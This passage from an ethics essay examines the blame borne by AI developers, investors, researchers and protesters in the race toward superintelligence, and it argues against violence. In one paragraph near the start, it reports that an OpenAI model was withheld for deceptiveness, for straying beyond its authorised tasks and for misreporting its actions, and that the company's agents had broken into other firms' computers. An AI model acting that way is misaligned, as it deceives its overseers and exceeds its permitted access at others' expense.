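A race with other developers justifies a developer in taking part only if her taking part lowers the risk, she has no safer way to have the same influence, and she does what she can to bring about a joint slowdown. If she is honestly and reasonably mistaken about the risk, she may still have an excuse.

People also use the race as an excuse by saying that competition left them no real choice. This excuse can hold even if taking part doesn't lower the risk, but only if we couldn't reasonably expect someone to resist the pressure. Under the Model Penal Code, a person can plead duress if threatened with unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness couldn't have resisted. The plea fails if he recklessly put himself in a position where such a threat was likely. Losing customers to a rival is nothing like a threat of force, and the founders of AI companies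 entered the race voluntarily, most of them knowing what it would be like.

Companies have also shown that they can hold back alone. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised tasks and at reporting its actions. OpenAI had also paused training that summer, after its agents broke into other companies' computers. Shelving a model is a much smaller step than giving up on superintelligence, and competition may make larger steps ruinous. But OpenAI withheld this model a month before its expected launch, so it can't claim that the race decides everything.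 Amodei can hardly claim this either, since his whole case for Anthropic is that the builders' choices determine the risk.

Häggström suggests four explanations for why the companies keep developing advanced AI. They think someone else would do it anyway, each believes humanity needs that company to get there first, they have a macho confidence that they can handle alignment in time, and the market rewards them. He stresses that explaining behaviour doesn't automatically excuse it. In his view, a company that follows the market and tells itself that someone else would do it anyway behaves like a player who never cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma.

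A defender can reply that some explanations for taking part are also good reasons. If humanity is safer when a particular company develops advanced AI first, that company has a justification. And someone who withholds cooperation only from people who won't cooperate isn't antisocial. But overconfidence and the desire for profit don't justify taking part, and they could make someone too ready to believe the other reasons. Before Amodei called for a slowdown, Häggström worried in an essay that glory and ambition were distorting Amodei's reasoning. Amodei's change of position answers part of that criticism, because he no longer argues for going as fast as possible.

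Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, compares developers to the Nazi officers who said at Nuremberg that they were only following orders. In *Holly's basilisk*, she sums up what she calls the "Anthropic Defense" as "the counterfactual made me do it". The comparison is unfair in one respect, because an officer who pleads orders denies that the decision was his, whereas Amodei says that he made the decision and that it made people safer. But Elmore also objects that this reasoning never requires a company to be more than slightly better than its worst competitor. This is a serious problem because the standard falls whenever a worse developer joins the race.

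Another Nuremberg defendant is a closer match. Franz Schlegelberger, who ran Germany's justice ministry in 1941 and 1942, told his judges that he had stayed in office because a worse man would have replaced him. They accepted that there was much truth in this, since his successor was worse, but they convicted him for what he had done while he stayed. He had helped to persecute people, which no AI developer has done by training a model. Still, the judges' reasoning implies that anyone who takes part to prevent something worse is responsible for what she does in the job, even if she is right about her replacement.

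## How blame is shared, and what it permits

Chief executives can't build advanced AI alone. Researchers make the models more capable, safety researchers test them, investors pay for the computers, and governments allow the work to continue. Other people only express support online. If the work is wrong, these people can't all be equally to blame for it.

### Degrees of complicity

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Hundreds of aircraft took part, and the city was already burning before many of the crews dropped their bombs. Probably no single airman made a noticeable difference to how many people died. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, hardly any of the airmen would be accountable for what happened. Kutz therefore proposes that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally play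 their part in it, even if the result would have been the same without them.

On this view, a researcher who makes models more powerful can't clear herself by saying that the company would have managed without her. But Kutz's principle doesn't determine how much blame she deserves. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin try to answer that question in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their cases is the camps in Zaire that sheltered Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide. Men who had led the killing controlled the camps and took some of the aid for their own forces. Aid workers had to choose between helping murderers and abandoning hungry people. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières pulled out, but many other agencies stayed.

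Lepora and Goodin think a helper's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much she contributes to it, and how responsible she is for contributing. She is less responsible if she had little choice or couldn't have known what she was helping with. They roughly multiply these factors, then add something if she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. So a tiny contribution to an enormous wrong can still matter a great deal, but someone who contributes nothing can be blamed at most for sharing that purpose. They also think complicity can be the right choice on balance. An aid worker who stayed in the camps did something bad by feeding killers, but she may have been right to stay.

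Suppose that a company is about to release a model with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that this is wrong. Three imaginary people have some connection with it:

| | Chief executive | Engineer | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Sets the company's pace and decides on the release | Makes training slightly faster, as several colleagues could | Posts e/acc slogans that few people read |
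| Knowledge | Has seen the test results and heard the safety staff | Has heard warnings but never looked into them | Knows only what he reads online |
| Control | Can delay the release | Can refuse to work on it or report a danger | Has none |
| Shared purpose | Wants to build superintelligence first | Wants interesting work | Wants superintelligence as soon as possible |
| Cost of refusing | Might lose the job but is already rich | Would lose her income and the visa that depends on it | Would lose nothing |

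The chief executive is the most to blame on almost every count. The engineer contributes more than the student does, but she has much more to lose by refusing. The student shares the chief executive's purpose but does almost nothing to advance it. We can criticise his attitude, but he isn't endangering anyone. That would change if he had a million followers and used them to defeat a safety law.

An early investor without whom the company would have failed contributed far more than someone whose pension fund now owns a few of its shares. Governments write none of the code, but they have more control than any company because they can stop all the developers in a country at once. Unlike the student, they also have a duty to protect the public. A minister who believes the risk is 10% and does nothing about it may therefore deserve more blame than most of the engineers.

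Blame also doesn't shrink as more people share it. If ten people push an occupied car off a cliff, each bears more than a tenth of the blame that one person would bear for committing the murder alone.

### Joining a company to make it safer

A safety researcher's share of the blame is harder to judge, because her work may both lower the risk and help the company sell its product. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to align AI. The method, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

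Her position resembles that of Bernard Williams's chemist George, who can take a weapons research job to keep out a keener rival. George's poor health limits the work he can do, and his family is suffering because his wife has to support them all. His wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research. Williams used the case to attack the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. If it were true, George would be as responsible for his rival's zeal as for his own. But Williams didn't think people should always refuse to do harm themselves. In a companion case, soldiers will kill twenty prisoners unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, and Williams thought Jim should probably do it.

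George could make the world safer only by working more slowly than his rival would, whereas a safety researcher hopes to make it safer by working well. But if she turned the job down, the company would probably hire someone else who cares about safety. She can therefore take credit only for how much better she is than the next applicant, not for the whole difference between having a safety team and not having one.

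In 2025, Anthropic offered the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a job helping to design Claude's character and the principles it should follow. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, mostly studying the dangers of AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains why he accepted, although he puts the chance that advanced AI will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He doesn't think cures or wealth can justify such a risk at present. He argues that even a selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years while researchers learned how to make superintelligence safer. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else will do so anyway. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on everyone, and that Anthropic's employees should face the fact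 that their company might cause human extinction.

Carlsmith believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. But he says he might be right to work there even if it did more harm than good. He accepts that people who join a harmful organisation usually strengthen what it already does. A particular job can still counteract this, and he thinks Evan Hubinger, among others, is right to do safety work at Anthropic. Even if such a job does good on balance, it may not be morally permissible, and Carlsmith relies mainly on intuition to judge whether it is. Lepora and Goodin's account offers him some support, since it allows that a person can be complicit and still make the right choice.

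Carlsmith's chosen role makes his case weaker than Hubinger's. He acknowledges an argument that better instructions would do little good because most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey them. He answers that an obedient system could also be dangerous, as King Midas found when he got exactly what he had asked for. Good instructions might also help with other problems, such as people using AI to seize power. These are sensible reasons to do the work, but they don't show that it would reduce extinction risk by much.

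One reader commented that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and thought Carlsmith could do more good by lobbying for an international treaty. This objection is stronger than any George faces, because George has few other jobs to choose from. Carlsmith says he can't rule out that he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he doesn't explain how he compared the options.

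He did take precautions. He needs Anthropic's approval only for public writing about his work there, and he would treat losing the freedom to write about other things as a strong reason to leave. He also plans to manage his finances so that he can quit comfortably. But money can still affect people's judgment without their noticing. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one person reported hardly ever thinking about money when arguing inside Anthropic for measures that would hurt its business. Another replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The way the students misread a lawsuit in their own side's favour suggests that the second commenter was right.

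Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he isn't confident that it would. An employee who shares that doubt should decide in advance what would make her resign. Otherwise she can always tell herself that she'll have more influence if she stays a little longer.

### Whether "evil" is the right word

In a debate on LessWrong in 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called on the public to stigmatise and ostracise those who lead the AI industry, work in it, fund it or defend it on social media, including safety researchers at the companies. Those who quit and blew the whistle could redeem themselves. Miller argued that people judge other people rather than abstract forces such as competition. He thinks nobody will believe critics are sincere if they say that an industry is endangering everyone's children but won't call the people responsible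 evil.

Drake Thomas, who works on making models more capable at Anthropic, thought "evil" was the wrong word for most of these people. He said they range from unremarkable people with a vague story about doing good to deeply principled people trying to improve the world. He said working at an AI company requires less of a moral failure than working at a tobacco company, even though the AI work could do far more damage. He believes his work lowers extinction risk but sees about a 25% chance that it is a terrible mistake.

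Miller answered that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill 8 billion. He thinks tobacco workers seem worse only because society has had decades to stigmatise them. If the risk is 10%, the expected toll from AI equals a century of tobacco deaths, so Miller is right that the stakes are far higher. But Thomas was judging character, which depends on what people believe. He conceded that someone who shared Miller's beliefs and took a typical job at an AI company would show a worse failure of character than a tobacco worker.

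Thomas also conceded that many of his colleagues had encountered serious arguments about the danger and failed to engage with them. He called this a stain on their character, but one that most people would have in their place. That makes the failure less surprising but does little to excuse it. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, about two-thirds of the volunteers obeyed orders to give a stranger what they thought were dangerous electric shocks. They weren't unusually wicked, but they still ought to have stopped. Another participant in the debate pointed out that most people never seek work that gives them so much power over others, and that those who seek it take on a duty to use that power well.

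Calling someone evil implies they are bad in general, and a person's job is poor evidence of that. Critics can say the work is wrong, and that an employee who refuses to examine the danger is negligent, without claiming to know the rest of her character. Stigma also works best on people who care what others think of them. If it drove out the most conscientious employees, the companies might become more dangerous. But it could also discourage talented students from applying, which might slow the whole industry.

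### Whether enmity makes AI more dangerous

The post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues that harsh language can increase the danger, because people who believe their opponents want to destroy them are less likely to seek an agreement and more likely to strike first. The post distinguishes enmity from conflict, in which people may still be looking for a solution that suits both sides. Its main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who told the US Secretary of War that AI company leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. It advises people to consider how often and to whom they say such things, even when they believe them.

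Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that enmity is often one-sided, and that people may need a warning when others already treat them as enemies. Another worried about honesty, saying that if the heads of two companies detest each other, a plan that relies on their cooperation will probably fail, and the people who make such plans need to know about the hostility. A third compared developers to a scientist who performs life-threatening experiments on people without their consent, and said that nobody should look for a compromise with him because he has to be stopped.

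But the law can stop the scientist, whereas no single government can stop every AI developer in the world. A worldwide slowdown needs companies and countries that distrust each other to make an agreement and believe that the others will keep it. Enmity between them is therefore much more dangerous than public anger at all of them. Harsh criticism doesn't rule out cooperation. In September 2026, critics accused AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives, and the heads of several rival companies still supported Dario Amodei's call to slow down.

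Another reply suggested, as a practical rule, condemning people's actions without labeling the people themselves. Someone called a murderer may decide that her critics can't be reasoned with, and people who might have persuaded her to quit may stop trying.

### What people may do about it

If developers are culpable, other people may criticise them, refuse to work for them and stop buying their products. Anyone may turn down a job or cancel a subscription for almost any reason, but a judgment of culpability can turn these options into duties. An engineer who concludes that her company is recklessly endangering everyone can't go on making its models more powerful merely because she likes the work. A customer contributes much less, so her duty to stop buying is weaker. Critics who own shares in AI companies may be hypocrites, but that doesn't make their criticism false.

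Regulation doesn't depend on blame either. Governments ground an unsafe aircraft even if its designers did nothing careless, and they could restrict advanced AI without deciding whether anyone at Anthropic is a bad person. Culpability matters more for punishment, but a state still shouldn't imprison an engineer for work that was legal when she did it.

Some campaigners go further and break the law. On February 22, 2025, members of the group Stop AI chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* reports that police offered to let the protesters continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, became the first member of the group to stand trial in the city.

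Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence for people who break the law to prevent a more serious harm, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The lawyer also tried to make Sam Altman testify, but the court cancelled the summons. To plead necessity in California, a defendant has to show that she faced an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, and did what a reasonable person would also have thought necessary. Kaufmyn could have moved to the pavement, and blocking one door for a few hours was unlikely to prevent extinction. A federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Schoon* (1991) that protesters can never use the defence when the law they break isn't the one they object to, because they can always petition Congress. That ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but it shows how unreceptive courts can be to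 such arguments.

Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified at the trial, but the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. The judge then dismissed one count on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail. Neither Gazetteer SF nor the district attorney mentions whether the judge let the jury consider the necessity defence.

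A protester can be morally justified without having a legal defence. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defended civil disobedience by people who act publicly and nonviolently, aim to persuade the majority, and accept the legal consequences. Kaufmyn comes close to this description because she acted openly, hurt nobody and said she was willing to go to jail. Other campaigners think lawbreaking is a mistake. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Holly Elmore told Fortune she had expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law.

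### Why blame doesn't license violence

Before Kaufmyn's trial, the AI researcher David Krueger said that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". He was calling for nonviolent action. But someone who took the comparison literally might conclude that attacking a developer is permissible, since a bystander may use force to stop a man playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger.

On April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set a gate on fire but injured no one. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that local prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges. He pleaded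 not guilty in May. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years but had never held a role or attended an event. Stop AI said he had once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. PauseAI answers that frightened people are more dangerous when they are alone, with no peaceful way to act and nobody urging restraint. Both claims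 could be true. If the danger is real, campaigners have to keep describing it, but they can also explain why attacking people is wrong.

One reason is that force in defence of others has to be necessary. The bystander may tackle the man with the revolver because there is no time to call the police. People who fear AI can vote, sue, strike, protest and lobby, and polls suggest that most Americans already want AI to slow down. These methods may fail, but it is too early to say that they have.

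Violence would also be very unlikely to work. Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that a ban on superintelligence would have to hold everywhere, and that stopping one executive, researcher or company wouldn't change AI's course because others would continue the work. He compares violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which is useless however desperate the parent is. A commenter on the essay objected that this doesn't reflect the reasoning of someone who thinks killing an executive would help. Such a person might hope, for example, to frighten other developers into quitting. But fear could just as easily drive the work into secret laboratories and turn the public against regulation. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in a 17-year bombing campaign against modern technology, and it did nothing to stop computers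 from advancing.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Those were mass movements against governments and occupying armies, so the figures are only a rough guide to a dispute about technology.

Yudkowsky's argument is awkward for critics of the industry, because if removing one researcher changes nothing, then a researcher who resigns changes little either. He admits that this is true "whether or not you consider it an excuse". But a resignation injures nobody and may persuade others to follow, so it can achieve much less and still be worthwhile.

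Violence would be disproportionate because it would injure people without reducing the risk of extinction. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on how the harm it does compares with the harm it actually prevents, not with the largest harm the attacker fears. The victims may also include relatives, neighbours and security guards, who aren't to blame for anything the company does.

Even someone who was sure that an attack would work would lack the authority to carry it out. In 1994, Paul Hill shot dead a Florida abortion doctor and the man escorting him, and said he was defending unborn children. Hill was as certain as anyone who fears AI. If private certainty were enough, people would have the authority to attack anyone they were convinced was doing something terrible. People disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is, so they need a public way to decide when to use force.

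Yudkowsky argues that a good state tells people in advance what it will punish, so they can avoid its force by obeying, whereas nobody can predict or avoid an attack by a stranger with a firebomb. He wants a treaty under which governments would close unauthorised data centres and, if diplomacy failed, destroy them with conventional airstrikes. Legal authority alone wouldn't justify such a strike. The governments ordering it would also have to show that nothing milder would work, and that the danger they were removing was greater than the danger of starting a war.
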